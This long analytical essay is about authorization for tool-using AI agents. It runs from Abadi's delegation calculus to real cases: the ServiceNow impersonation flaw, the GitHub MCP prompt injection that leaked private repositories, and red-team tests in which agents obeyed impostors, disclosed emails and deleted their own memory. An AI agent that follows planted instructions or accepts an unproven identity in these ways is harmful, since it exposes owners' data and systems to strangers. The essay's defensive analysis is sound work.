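| **User names STAT for debugging output** | Granted, wrongly | Refused |
| **User names their own file** | Granted, on the user's own permission | Granted |
| **Compiler records usage statistics in STAT** | Granted | Granted, since the compiler quotes nobody here |

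These are access control lists, and they give the right answer with three parties because the compound name keeps the information that Close complained was lost. Unlike Tymshare's "switch hats" call, the notation extends easily to more parties. For example, a third program C can quote the compiler quoting the user, written as C|Comp|User.

The compiler still has to quote the user every time the request is really the user's. If its programmers forget to do so in one place, the billing file is exposed again.

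Quoting also doesn't prove that A has anything to do with B. A hostile workstation could quote a user who has never touched it. Abadi and colleagues therefore prefer a version in which A signs a certificate in advance. For a request r, the server then reasons as follows:

1. A says (B serves A). A has signed a statement that B is A's delegate.
2. (B|A) says r. B has signed a message attributing r to A.
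3. If the server trusts A to appoint delegates, it concludes that (B for A) says r.

The server looks for "B for A" on the list for r. The entry may depend on both names, so a file server can refuse requests from a workstation known to be malicious even if a genuine user has logged in there. Delegation can also pass through several steps, as in "C for (B for A)".

Abadi and colleagues found that deciding whether to grant a request takes exponential time in a fairly general form of their calculus. When they restricted how people write access lists and group memberships, they got an algorithm simple enough to explain to users, and a prototype ran at adequate speed. Their logic leaves out time, so it can't distinguish a fresh message from a replayed one.

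### Putting the history into the name

In a later design, the operating system reports the source of a request, rather than the program. Abadi, Birrell and Wobber observed in *Access Control in a World of Software Diversity* (2005) that people are happy for a word processor to open their documents but not for adware to do so, although ordinary systems treat both programs as the user. In their design, whenever one program starts another, the system adds the new program's name to the principal. A "+" marks the start of a program, and an "@" marks a role that a program has adopted, such as acting for a user it has just logged in.

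If Andrew logs in, opens the command shell bash and uses it to run the file-display program cat, the file system receives a request from the following principal (with the folder names left out):

login @ andrew + bash + cat

An access list is then a pattern that these names can match. One example admits the user Ted only if he logged in over a remote connection and the last program in the chain is Microsoft Word. A program can't hide which program started it, because the operating system writes the name.

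*Authorizing Applications in Singularity* (2007), by Wobber, Yumerefendi and colleagues, describes a version of the design built into an experimental Microsoft operating system. The program guarding a resource could see each step that had led to a request. The one kind of exception was for trusted services, such as file servers, which could drop the earlier names and start a new chain. Wobber and colleagues argued that this was necessary to keep the names and policies simple.

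This design would partly solve the compiler's problem. The owner of BILL could leave the compiler off BILL's list, but STAT would remain exposed, because the compiler would have the same name whether it was recording statistics or writing a user's debugging output. Singularity gives each process one fixed principal, and Wobber and colleagues suggest using several processes where a program needs several identities. The compiler's developers would therefore have to move debugging output into a separate process without access to STAT, which again requires them to notice the danger first.

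The planted ticket is a harder case because reading a ticket doesn't start a program. The name would end in the same assistant and refund tool whether the staff member or the ticket caused the refund. In principle, the system could also record everything a program had read. Wobber and colleagues considered adding details such as a program's parameters and open files, but decided that useful policies would soon become too difficult to write. Naumann and co-authors note that access control based on the full history is safe but may stop authorised code from doing its work merely because less trusted code ran earlier.

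### An invoice summary that ends in a payment

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives an example of how these losses add up when agents pass work to one another. A user asks an orchestrator, an agent that assigns parts of a task to other agents, to summarise the invoices in an inbox, which requires only permission to read. One of the emails contains a request for payment. The orchestrator passes this request to a finance agent without passing on the read-only restriction. The finance agent hands the request to a payment tool with a valid credential, and the payment goes through.

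The payment service has authenticated its caller correctly. No credential was stolen, forged or expired. But the service can't detect that the user authorised only reading or that an email prompted the payment.

Let U be the user, O the orchestrator, F the finance agent and M the email. The service receives only "F says pay". Abadi and colleagues have an expression for a principal that deliberately gives up some of its power, "A as R", where R is a role. If the user had delegated in a reading role and the chain had survived both handovers, the service would have received

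F for (O for (U as Reader)) says pay

A sensible list of who may request payments would not include an agent that reads email, so the payment service would refuse the request without needing to know anything about the email.

Now change the task, so that the user asks the orchestrator to pay the invoices that are due. The delegation has to cover payments, and the role becomes Payer. If a stranger has planted a false invoice in the inbox, the service receives

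F for (O for (U as Payer)) says pay

for the false invoice and the real ones alike. Limits on the amount or the recipient might catch it, but the record of delegation doesn't. The service would need to know that the false request was really F|O|M, with the email as its source.

*Authorization Architectures* makes the same distinction with two graphs. The delegation graph records who holds authority and who passed it to whom, while the provenance graph records where content came from and where it can flow. An inbox belongs in both because the agent needs permission to read it and strangers can write to it. The summary task involves both a delegation error and a provenance error, because the payment exceeded the agent's delegated authority and was prompted by text that should not have been able to trigger a payment. The payment task involves only the provenance error, so a system that tracks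 delegation perfectly would still pay the stranger.

Longer chains may also span more than one company. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* expects agents to interact increasingly across organisations and to fail in ways that no single organisation's controls can address. If the finance agent belongs to an outside firm, the payment service has to decide how much to believe that firm's account of the chain. Wobber and colleagues faced this problem with names from remote machines. The remote machine must send credentials to support a name, because the name alone is not evidence. A software publisher trusted on one machine may also be unknown on another.

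### What common agent software keeps track of

*Delegation Without Trust*, dated 31 August 2026, examines how much of this information current software preserves. Its two authors work for VotalAI, a company that sells controls for agents. They assume that an attacker controls everything the model outputs, and ask whether the agent can still be limited to the authority that someone explicitly delegated to it. The paper covers four threats: an agent misusing legitimate authority, a stolen credential, an agent gaining permissions its task doesn't need, and a compromised sub-agent with too much access.

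The paper derives eight requirements from these threats. Each grant of authority must be traceable to a human and must only become narrower as agents pass it on. Credentials must work only for the program that received them, expire quickly, change regularly and be revocable. The system must keep a log that reveals tampering, and software outside the model must make the authorization decisions.

They began with a test system of their own, meant to represent common practice. It gave one broad credential to the main agent, which passed it unchanged to other agents, and it let the model decide which actions to allow. All four attacks succeeded. With an attacker in control of the model, that result follows almost directly from the design, and it says little about actual products. The examination of four widely used systems is more informative:

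| System | How they examined it | What it provides by default |
|---|---|---|
| **LangGraph 1.2.10** | Ran it, with a script in place of the model | None of the eight requirements |
| **CrewAI 1.15.13** | Inspected the code that runs tools | None |
| **AutoGen 0.7.5** | Inspected the code that runs tools | None |
| **Model Context Protocol, July 2026 authorization rules** | Read the specification | Short-lived credentials in full, several others in part, no narrowing between agents |

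The first three are toolkits for building agents. Their makers don't present them as authorization systems, and a developer can add the missing checks. The Model Context Protocol is a standard way to connect agents to tools. Its rules tie each credential to a particular server, which limits what someone who steals it can do, but they don't require an agent to pass on less authority than it has.

Some of the analysis's finer ratings are unreliable. One table credits the protocol with partial support for changing and revoking credentials and none for logging, while another reverses these ratings. But the analysis consistently finds that nothing narrows authority between agents. This finding is the most important one for the invoice summary, where the read-only restriction disappeared at a handover.

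A comparison of nine identity and delegation standards found that none meets all eight requirements alone. Existing standards cover most of the parts, but no standard combination of them issues a credential at each handover that is narrower in scope than the last, tied to its recipient, short-lived and checked outside the model. Practice may be worse than the specifications. More than 40% of 7,973 live Model Context Protocol servers offered tools without authentication, according to a survey by Zhou and colleagues cited in *Delegation Without Trust*.

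The authors then built the missing combination as a broker, a program of about 160 lines that checks every tool call. It blocked their four attacks and eleven attempts to break its own design, and it accepted none of 200,000 forged credentials. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 available actions with an ordinary shared credential, but only 1.5 on average with the broker. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, which is negligible compared with a model's response time. The tests did not use a live model, and the authors have not released the code.

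Cutting the number of actions from 8,100 to 1.5 is a large gain, but an attacker who has hijacked the agent can still use the 1.5 that remain. A check on delegated authority can block only misuse that falls outside the task. If the task is to pay invoices, paying the stranger's invoice may count as part of it.

### What a delegation token proves

Many of the standards in that comparison use signed tokens. OAuth is the common standard for giving a program limited access to a person's account on another service. Its Token Exchange extension lets a program trade its token for a new one to use at the next step. The new token can record on whose behalf the program is acting, so people call it an on-behalf-of token. Macaroons are another kind of token, to which any holder can add restrictions before passing it on, but from which no holder can remove them.

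An on-behalf-of token is much better than impersonation, in which each program presents itself as the user and the final service receives only the user's name. With the token, the payment service could identify the finance agent and the orchestrator as well as the user. In the discussion that Miller began, Karp blamed impersonation for a well-known group of failures between cloud services and said it is common in systems built from many small services.

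A valid token of this kind can show who granted the authority, which programs it passed through, and that nobody has altered the restrictions. If the service also checks that the token belongs to the program presenting it, a thief can't easily use it elsewhere. But a person usually grants the authority before the agent has worked out what to do. *Authorization Architectures* points out that a request such as "summarize and send the report" states a goal, from which the model infers the operations. An OAuth permission to send email doesn't specify the task, the recipient or the content, and it may remain valid after the task ends.

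The calculus makes the gap precise. Abadi and colleagues define delegation with the help of an imaginary principal D, a server that vouches for delegates:

- B serves A means (B|A) ⇒ (D|A)
- B for A means (B ∧ D)|A, in which B and D jointly quote A

After A has signed the delegation, D backs every request that B attributes to A without consulting A. This makes the scheme convenient, because B can make requests while A is away. But A's signature is evidence only that B serves A, not that A wanted the particular request r. The only evidence for that is B's statement. Adding more agents to the chain adds more signatures of the same kind, but no signature by A on r.

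In SC Media's *After the identity fix* (2026), the engineer Nik Kale describes a user asking an agent to summarise a PDF that contains hidden instructions. Following them, the agent changes a customer's email address to one the attacker controls and triggers a password reset. The agent's credentials are narrow and short-lived, and the chain of delegation is intact, but the user asked for neither action. Kale argues that authentication identifies the agent, authorization determines what it can access, and delegation tokens show whose authority it is using, but no layer checks whether the user wanted the action.

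Kale proposes that software outside the model should sign a record of the user's original request and the operation it calls for. The record would accompany each tool call, and the tool would refuse an operation that didn't match it. This would stop both the email change and the payment in the invoice summary, because a request for a summary calls for neither. It would give less protection to a user who asks the agent to pay the invoices that are due, because paying the false invoice also matches the record. A record that listed each recipient and amount would be stronger, but somebody would have to list them before the agent read the invoices, or from a source that strangers can't write to.

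Kale's second proposal in SC Media is to split important actions into a draft and a separate confirmation. The confirming tool would check that the draft was recent and could ask a person to approve it. Only the approval addresses who initiated the action, because a draft caused by planted text can be just as recent as one the user requested.

### When the intermediary is a language model

Quoting depends on the intermediary to report its source truthfully. This is reasonable to arrange with a compiler or a workstation, because programmers decide where in the code a request comes from the user, write the quotation at that point, and can test that it works. Anyone who doubts the program can leave Comp|User off the list.

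A language model gives no comparable assurance, because it can mistake planted text for part of the user's request and wrongly name the user as the source. The planted text can also be worded as if it came from the user or the user's manager. In the notation, the orchestrator produces O|U when it should produce O|M. A signature on that message proves only that the orchestrator sent it, not that the attribution is correct.

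*Authorization Architectures* raises a version of this problem for systems that decide what to allow based on recorded facts, such as the purpose of a request or the trustworthiness of its source. If the surrounding software can't supply those facts reliably, the system will either refuse too much or rely on "attributes produced by the very model it governs". In the second case, an attacker who can influence the model's choice of action can also influence the evidence for allowing it.

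The software around the model could write the quotation instead, as the operating system does in Singularity. That software can identify which texts entered the model's context, but without reliable instruction attribution it can't identify which of them caused the payment. It also matters where the check happens. A payment service is well placed to refuse a payment but usually receives only a credential, while software close to the model has access to the emails but is easier to bypass.

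There is an honest way to express what the surrounding software does know. The calculus writes A ∨ B for the group whose only members are A and B. After the orchestrator has read the email, the software can truthfully report

O|(U ∨ M) says pay

which means that the orchestrator is quoting either the user or the email. This principal is weaker than O|U, so a list that trusts the orchestrator when it quotes the user won't accept it unless the email also speaks for the user. The stranger's payment fails, but so does every payment the user really wanted, as Naumann and co-authors would predict of a check based on full history. In the shop, the assistant could read a single ticket from the public contact form and then be unable to issue any refund for the rest of the session, including those that the staff member had asked for.

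## ServiceNow: an agent platform that accepted strangers as employees

In the forged web request and the invoice summary, the service identified the right account but could not detect who had prompted the request. A flaw in ServiceNow's software was more basic, because it led the platform to attribute a stranger's request to an uninvolved employee. ServiceNow sells a cloud platform on which large organisations run help desks and other internal work, partly with AI agents. In October 2025 Aaron Costello, who leads research at the security company AppOmni, found that anyone who knew an employee's email address could have an agent act as that employee. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-12420 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and ServiceNow rated its severity 9.3 out of 10.

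### How the platform identifies people on outside chat services

ServiceNow's chatbot, Virtual Agent, is older than its AI agents and much less flexible. It identifies what a user wants and starts a "topic", which AppOmni describes as a workflow that a developer has written in advance for one task, such as resetting a password or filing a ticket. Employees can use the chatbot from Slack or Microsoft Teams without logging in to ServiceNow.

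Each outside service has a configuration record, called a provider, on the platform. One part of the record translates incoming messages into the chatbot's format, and another determines who sent them. The service first presents a secret, which works like a password and shows that it may use that provider. The platform then links the person chatting to a ServiceNow account, and the rest of the conversation runs with that account's permissions. Without a link, the conversation runs in guest mode, according to ServiceNow's *Supported Virtual Agent and Agent Chat features for custom chat integrations*.

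The link depends on an email address. ServiceNow employee Victor Chen explains in a customer guide that the platform authenticates the provider, then looks for a ServiceNow profile with the email address in the request. ServiceNow's *Account linking in pre-built messaging integrations*, which covers Slack and Teams, describes a user as "authenticated" once the two addresses match.

This can be a reasonable arrangement. Employees have to log in to Teams, so Microsoft has a good basis for reporting which address belongs to the person chatting. ServiceNow's sample script appears to take the address from the messaging service's response, not from anything the person typed. In the notation of Abadi and colleagues, the platform receives "Teams|Employee says r" and trusts Teams to quote employees accurately. The address only identifies the employee Teams is quoting, and can't prove anything by itself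 because colleagues, customers and suppliers all know it.

### A shared secret and an unproven address

ServiceNow later added providers for AI agents, so that agents outside the platform could communicate with agents on it. These providers had two weaknesses.

All the providers used the same unchanging secret for every ServiceNow customer. Anyone who learned it could pose as an approved outside service to any organisation where the providers were active. The providers also linked a requester to an employee's account by email address alone, though the requester supplied the address and no trustworthy service confirmed it. They did not ask for multi-factor authentication, a further proof of identity such as a code from an app on the employee's phone.

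Together, the two weaknesses let a stranger name any employee and have the platform treat the conversation as that employee's. A password and phone code on the organisation's own login page would not have stopped this, because the request never passed through that page. Fixing either weakness would have prevented the impersonation. If each customer had had its own well-kept secret, only a service the customer had chosen could have named an employee. If linking had required real proof, a stranger with the shared secret could only have chatted as a guest.

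The agent providers had no equivalent of the signed certificate that Abadi and colleagues use against false quoting, and ServiceNow required nothing from the employee.

Even so, AppOmni judged the risk from these two weaknesses alone to be "relatively minimal". The worst thing Costello found an impostor could do was send a message to the organisation's human support staff under a trusted employee's name, in the hope that they would act on it. The replies went to an address fixed in the provider's configuration, so the impostor could not read them or answer follow-up questions. The risk was low mainly because the old chatbot's topics allowed so few actions that a false identity was of little use.

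### From impersonation to administrator access

The dedicated interface for outside agents required the caller to have a ServiceNow account, but it worked by converting each request into the chatbot's format and placing it in the chatbot's queue. From this, Costello worked out that a request through the older chat interface could start the same internal topic, which ran AI agents. The chat interface did not require a ServiceNow login. It relied on the provider's secret and the link to an account, and both had failed.

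The impostor's next steps depended on which agents were available. ServiceNow's AI agent application came with some example agents, and one of them, meant for managing records, had a tool that could create a record in any table. User accounts on ServiceNow are records, and so are the entries that give an account its role. That agent could therefore create a new account and make it an administrator.

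In Costello's demonstration, a request in an administrator's name got the agent to do both. Costello then set a password for the new account through the ordinary reset page and logged in with full control of the platform. The lack of visible replies, which had made the support-desk trick so weak, hardly mattered here because the agent could use the result of one step in the next without the impostor seeing it.

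As a safeguard, ServiceNow had set the tool to "supervised" mode, so the agent asked for confirmation before creating each record. The question went into the conversation, where the impostor couldn't see it but could still approve it, because the platform accepted the approval on the same evidence as the original request. Kale's proposed confirmation step would fail in the same way if the draft and the approval came through the same channel. Sending the question to the real administrator's phone or logged-in session would probably have stopped the attack, and it would have alerted the administrator.

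### Why the action limits did not help

ServiceNow's platform had several action limits, and a description of them on paper could look quite reassuring:

| Limit | What it was supposed to restrict | Why it did not stop the impostor |
|---|---|---|
| **Predefined workflows** | The chatbot could only follow topics that developers had written | One topic ran AI agents, which took their task as free text |
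| **Channel settings** | People understood that an agent had to be deployed to a suitable channel before anyone could use it outside testing | The internal topic could run any active agent, deployed or not |
| **The user's permissions** | The agent could do only what the user it was serving could do | The impostor chose to be an administrator |

The workflow and channel limits had gaps. A list of approved workflows restricts little if one of them can start an agent that does almost anything, and the channel settings did not cover the route Costello found. Fixing either gap could have prevented the administrator takeover, but the impostor could still have used any agents that remained available, under any employee's name.

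The limit based on the user's permissions worked as designed. The platform checked the agent's request against the permissions of the person the agent was serving, which is the remedy the Tymshare case seems to call for. But the platform had mistaken a stranger for an administrator. Administrators may create accounts and assign roles, so the request passed the check.

In a description reproduced in a public database by GCVE (2026), ServiceNow says an outsider could impersonate a user and "perform the operations that the impersonated user is entitled to perform". This accurately describes a failure to authenticate the initiator, yet ServiceNow classified the flaw as "execution with unnecessary privileges", which is a failure of limits. The label fits the example agent, since few customers are likely to have needed a sample that writes to every table, but it fits the impersonation badly. A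 real administrator needs those privileges, and removing them from everyone would leave nobody able to run the platform.

The case also exposes an assumption in the framework of Siu and colleagues, whose conditions for a secure action refer to a set of authenticated sources that the framework takes as given. According to the platform's records, the administrator belonged to that set, the instruction came from the administrator, and creating the account served the task, so the action looks secure. The framework can't detect that someone used an email address to pass as the administrator. Delegation tokens would have the same problem, since every token issued later in the chain would carry the wrong name.

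A better language model would not have helped much either. The agent received a task from someone the platform had identified as an administrator, and it asked for confirmation twice. It did not mistake text in a document for an instruction, as happens in indirect prompt injection. The cause of CVE-2025-12420 seems largely that of an ordinary web vulnerability, since a conventional program that created arbitrary records for unverified callers would have been just as dangerous. But the agent turned a route built for narrow chatbot tasks into one that accepted almost any task an administrator could describe.

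### Disclosure, repairs and what they left open

Costello reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. ServiceNow acknowledged the report the same day, and on 30 October it updated most of the systems it hosts and emailed its customers. The Stack reported that only customers could read the advisory at first. The public entry in the vulnerability catalogue appeared on 12 January 2026, and AppOmni published Costello's full account that week. ServiceNow told Costello that the delay was meant to give customers who run the software themselves time to install the update.

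ServiceNow said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before the fix, according to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw on 14 January, though it noted that attackers could automate the attack and gain total control. The lack of evidence is reassuring up to a point. An attack of this kind would leave records of an administrator's account asking an agent to do things administrators do, and an investigator would have to notice the unusual route. (In June 2026 ServiceNow disclosed unauthorised access to some customers' systems through a different flaw, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. It later suggested that security researchers might have been responsible, according to ThaiCERT's *ServiceNow Warns of Severe RCE Vulnerability in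 AI Platform*.)

AppOmni calls the flaw the most severe AI-driven vulnerability anyone has found. That claim deserves some caution because AppOmni sells a product that protects ServiceNow's agents. But GCVE's record includes a separate NIST score of 9.8 out of 10, on an older version of the severity scale, so the evidence that the flaw is serious doesn't come only from AppOmni.

ServiceNow changed both controls. It replaced the providers' credentials to keep strangers from posing as an approved service, and removed the record-management agent from customers' systems to limit the damage. Either change would have stopped the attack as Costello demonstrated it. The new credentials shut out people who knew the old secret, but they don't make an email address better proof of identity. If the providers still accept an email address alone, somebody who steals a new credential can impersonate employees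 again. Removing the agent makes impersonation much less useful until a customer builds another agent with similar powers.

AppOmni therefore describes both as "point-in-time fixes" and recommends requiring multi-factor authentication whenever a provider links an account. That would have stopped the attacker from impersonating a user, even with the shared secret. Adding this requirement takes more than changing a setting, because the script that links the account must also perform the check. Since the check happens when the account is linked, it establishes whose conversation it is, but not who is behind each later request.

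The rest of AppOmni's advice concerns action limits. It recommends that organisations review agents before deploying them and switch off those they don't use, since an active agent could be run even if nobody had deployed it. ServiceNow's management tools flag agents that have been idle for more than 90 days. Costello told The Stack that customers can do little when a vendor's agent is at fault, and that their only real defence is to keep an inventory of agents and remove excessive powers. But customers can also require multi-factor authentication for any provider, as AppOmni itself recommends. Still, no customer could have known from its own configuration that every other customer had the same secret.

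Even if the platform correctly identified the user an agent was working for, the agent's instructions could still come from someone else. CyberScoop describes related research in which AppOmni showed that an employee with few permissions could put instructions in a data field that a more privileged colleague's agent later read. That agent could then recruit more powerful agents to carry them out. The attack worked even with ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection switched on. ServiceNow said it had intentionally designed agents to find and call on one another, and it clarified its documentation.

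### Agents that judge identity from conversation

ServiceNow's platform used a fixed rule to decide whom it was serving, though the rule accepted poor evidence. Many personal agents leave that decision to the language model. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested six such agents, two using Claude Opus 4.6 and four using Kimi K2.5, an openly available model. Each agent had an owner, an email account, long-term memory and access to Discord, a chat service. It could also run commands on its own virtual machine, with no restrictions on its tools. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

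The study reports individual cases rather than failure rates because its purpose was to establish that such failures occur. The researchers made many attempts and did not record every unsuccessful one. The software was also at an early stage. The results therefore show several ways an agent can come to obey a stranger, but not how often it would.

Some of the failures involved researchers who were not the agents' owners and did not pretend to be. They asked agents to list, create and transfer files, and the agents complied with most requests that did not look obviously harmful. One researcher invented an urgent problem and persuaded an agent to hand over a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that researcher, and then the full text of nine. Another agent refused to reveal a social security number in an email, but disclosed it when asked for the whole email.

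The agents had enough information to tell that the person asking was not the owner, but no rule specified what such a person could ask for. The missing step was authorization, so better authentication alone would not have prevented these disclosures. ServiceNow had the opposite problem. It set detailed permissions for each user but did a poor job of checking who the user was.

The same request could also get different answers. When one researcher asked two agents to move a file, one refused and the other complied, although both ran on the same model and had the same owner. The agents later discussed the request and agreed on a more cautious policy. That was a good result, but an owner who relies on it cannot predict which answer a stranger will get.

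The agent's response to impersonation was even more clearly inconsistent. After an agent turned a researcher away, the researcher changed their Discord display name to match the owner's. In the same channel, the agent noticed that the account's permanent user ID had not changed, and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. The agent could not see the earlier conversation there and accepted the name as genuine. It deleted the files that held its memory and instructions at the impostor's request, and let the impostor reassign administrative control. Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner before one of them succeeded.

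Like the email address at ServiceNow, a display name identifies the owner but doesn't prove that the owner is the one using it. Discord also supplied a permanent ID, which is better evidence, but the agent used it in only one of the two channels. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's ID into the agent's instructions so that it is available in every conversation. It would be more dependable to have ordinary software check the ID before the model receives a privileged request, because software would give the same answer every time. Software is also easier to correct. Engineers can find and change a wrong rule, as they could at ServiceNow, but a model's judgement about who seems to be speaking doesn't come from a single rule that they could change.

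A permanent ID is still only as trustworthy as the account behind it. In another test, a researcher emailed two agents, claiming to be their real owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents correctly rejected the story, but they confirmed their decision by asking the person using the Discord account whether they were the owner, and accepted the answer that they were. A thief using the account would have given the same answer. The agents also rejected every other form of proof the researcher offered, so an owner who really had lost the account could not have regained control that way.

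## The GitHub assistant: the right user, approved tools and a stranger's instruction

ServiceNow's platform mistook a stranger for an administrator, but an agent can follow a stranger's instructions even when the platform identifies everyone correctly. The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this in May 2025 on GitHub, a website where many programmers store their code and discuss changes to it.

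GitHub keeps each project in a repository, which can be public or private. On a public repository, anyone with an account can normally post an issue (a bug report or request), and everyone can read pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. GitHub also offers a tool server, based on the Model Context Protocol, that lets an agent read issues and files and open pull requests for a user. The user supplies a token, and the agent can reach whatever the token gives access to, which often includes private repositories.

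### The demonstration

For Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner set up a demo account with one public repository, containing a simple Pac-Man game, and several private ones with personal projects and details about the account's supposed owner. They posted an issue on the game's repository, as an attacker would, with instructions for any agent that read it. Then, acting as the owner, they gave an agent running on Claude 4 Opus a harmless request that led it to read the repository's issues.

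The agent worked through the issues until it reached the planted one, then followed the instructions in it. It collected information from the private repositories and put it into a pull request on the public one. Anybody could then read the names of the private projects and the owner's salary and plan to move to South America. The data belonged to the demo account, so no real user lost anything.

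Ntousakis (2026), in *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, breaks the attack into four steps. The agent lists the issues, lists the repositories it can reach, reads a file in each of them, and writes what it found to the public repository. Consider the checks that apply when the agent reads a private file in the third step:

| Check | What it establishes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **User logged in** | The account belongs to the person using the agent | Correct, the owner made the request |
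| **Token valid** | GitHub issued the token, and it covers this repository | Correct, the owner supplied it |
| **Tool permitted** | The agent may use the tool for reading files | Correct, the owner connected it |
| **Call well formed** | The call has the required values and names a real file | Correct |

The same checks pass when the agent writes to the public repository. They would also pass if the owner had asked for a public page describing all their projects, because none of them depends on where the instruction came from. GitHub records which account posted each issue, but the agent's request for a private file included the owner's token and nothing about the issue that had prompted it.

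Milanta and Beurer-Kellner therefore say the server's code had no flaw. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* also describes everything in the attack as working as designed.

The owner's exact request affects how suspicious the last step looks. If the owner only asks what the open issues are, the agent has no reason to open a pull request. In DevClass's and Ntousakis's versions, the owner also asks the agent to deal with the issues, so a pull request is expected.

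The agent also can't ignore every instruction in an issue. A commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) contrasts this problem with SQL injection, which programmers fixed by keeping user input separate from commands. Here the input is supposed to act as an instruction. An outsider who reports a bug wants the code changed, and an agent that fixes bugs has to act on that request to some extent.

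### The lethal trifecta

The developer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", has a name for the combination that made this leak possible. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent all three of the following:

- access to private data
- exposure to text that an attacker can write
- a way to send information out

The GitHub server provided all three by itself, and each has an ordinary use. Maintainers of public projects have to read what strangers report, developers want help with their private code, and a coding agent that can't submit changes has limited value. Someone reviewing the tools one at a time for an allowlist would reasonably approve them all, because the harm comes from using them in sequence, as with the file that Siu and colleagues' agent copied into a repository and then made public.

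The leak required access to the owner's other repositories, text from an outsider and a way to publish, so removing any one of them would have prevented it. The owner could have supplied a token that opened only the game's repository, which would have been enough for a task confined to the game. The other two are harder to remove, because the agent can't help with most bug reports without reading outsiders' text, or submit a fix without a way to publish. It is also difficult to block every route by which data could leave, because loading an image from a web address can be enough to send stolen data to whoever runs the site.

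Willison notes that vendors have fixed almost all the reported attacks of this kind on their own products, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. They can't do that for users who assemble their own agents. For example, someone may connect one tool that reads email and another that posts to the web, and neither tool's maker controls the combination.

The trifecta is a good rule of thumb for data theft, but it leaves out other kinds of harm. The planted $50 refund requires only text from a stranger and a refund tool. An operator could keep all private data away from the support assistant and still pay refunds on planted tickets.

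Milanta and Beurer-Kellner recommend a rule that limits an agent to one repository per session. Once the agent has opened the game's repository, software blocks any call that names a different one. Because the rule depends on the session's history, it can stop a harmful sequence of calls that are each permissible alone. It would have stopped this leak without anyone having to work out which text caused which call. Ntousakis's SAMOS, one of several systems that track data flow, similarly blocks an agent from reading private material after it has read public material.

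The one-repository rule also blocks an owner who wants to copy something from a private project into a public one. It doesn't protect the public repository itself, where a planted issue could still lead the agent to propose bad code. And it covers only GitHub, so an agent that also has an email tool could still send private data out by email. Invariant Labs sells software that enforces such rules, though that doesn't make its recommendation wrong. Willison is more suspicious of products that try to detect planted text, because even if a filter catches 95% of attacks, an attacker can keep trying until one gets through.

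### Asking the owner before each call

Claude Desktop, the program in the demonstration, by default asks the user to confirm each tool call. The attack could therefore succeed only if the user approved every call it required or had told the program to stop asking. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner say that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching what the agent does.

A confirmation could in principle supply exactly what a delegation token lacks, which is evidence from the owner about a particular request r. If the owner reads r and approves it, the system has

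U says r

where U is the owner. It no longer matters much whose text first suggested the action, because the owner has now asked for it too.

This works only if the owner sees the whole of r and understands what it will do. In the GitHub demonstration, the first three steps only list and read things, and the owner has every right to read their own files. The leak becomes visible in the last step, if the confirmation box shows both the private text and its public destination. If the box shows only the tool's name, the owner sees that the agent wants to open a pull request, as it would for a bug fix. Even if the box shows the full text, the owner may have to read a long code change to find the few sentences that don't belong.

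Some harmful actions look right even when shown in full. A staff member who sees a request to refund $50 on order 4417 can't tell that text hidden in a ticket prompted it. The box would be more useful if it also listed what the assistant had read from outside the company since the staff member's last instruction, which ordinary software can record.

When the owner clicks "Always Allow" for pull requests, the decision applies to every future call to that tool, including calls whose contents don't exist yet, rather than to r alone. This puts the tool on an allowlist, which replaces a check on who wanted the action with another limit on what the agent may do. The owner probably doesn't notice the change.

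DevClass observes that the protocol's specification calls for human approval of tool calls, but that people who use agents heavily find it burdensome to understand each one. If a developer confirmed 100 calls a day and one in 10,000 was hostile, they would see one hostile call every hundred days on average, among 9,999 harmless ones. By then they would have learned that clicking "yes" is nearly always correct.

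According to DevClass, Milanta and Beurer-Kellner suspect that users stop checking, but they give no figure for how many. The closest available figures are severity scores for a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's agent for the Chrome browser. TechRadar reports that the flaw scores 7.7 out of 10 when the agent asks before acting and 9.6 when it doesn't. These scores come from a standard formula for rating vulnerabilities and don't measure how many people would notice a bad request and refuse it.

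That flaw is also a plain failure to authenticate the initiator. Constantin (2026) explains in *AI agent security* that the agent waits for a click before running one of nine built-in tasks, which include reading the user's Gmail and calendar, but never checks whether the click is real, so another browser extension can forge it. The browser already marks clicks that a program has generated, so the source of a click is easy to establish, unlike the source of an instruction inside a language model.

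The Hacker News (2026) adds that the other extension must already be able to run a script on Anthropic's website, which narrows the danger somewhat. In May, after an earlier flaw had let such extensions give the agent arbitrary instructions, Anthropic restricted them to the fixed set of tasks. This greatly reduced what a forged request could do but didn't address who was making the request, and in July the security company Manifold found that the current version still accepted forged clicks.

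In its default mode, Claude for Chrome shows the user an approval box before carrying out a forged task. This is useful but may not be dependable. Notebookcheck reported in August that researchers at Zenity, another security company, had defeated this mode too. Zenity's Stav Cohen advises users to assume that someone will hijack the agent, and to remove any access it doesn't need.

Makers of agents are moving away from frequent confirmations. Willison notes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that in 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on several plans for its coding agent Claude Code. This mode spares users most approval prompts. If people approve nearly everything anyway, they may lose little protection, but the agent then depends more on its other controls.

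### What GitHub changed

Milanta and Beurer-Kellner argued that GitHub alone could not solve the problem by changing its server. GitHub has nevertheless made several changes to the server, at least one of which is directly relevant to the demonstration.

In August 2025 GitHub (2025) announced that the server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for exposed secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and block them. This prevents one of the most damaging kinds of leak, but it probably wouldn't have caught the one in the demonstration, because a salary and a plan to move abroad don't look like credentials.

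In December GitHub (2025) announced three more measures. One let users switch on individual tools instead of whole groups, so that an agent meant to read files and issues need not have tools for writing. Another made the server strip out invisible characters and other hidden text by default. This helps against instructions hidden from human readers, but has no effect on instructions in plain English.

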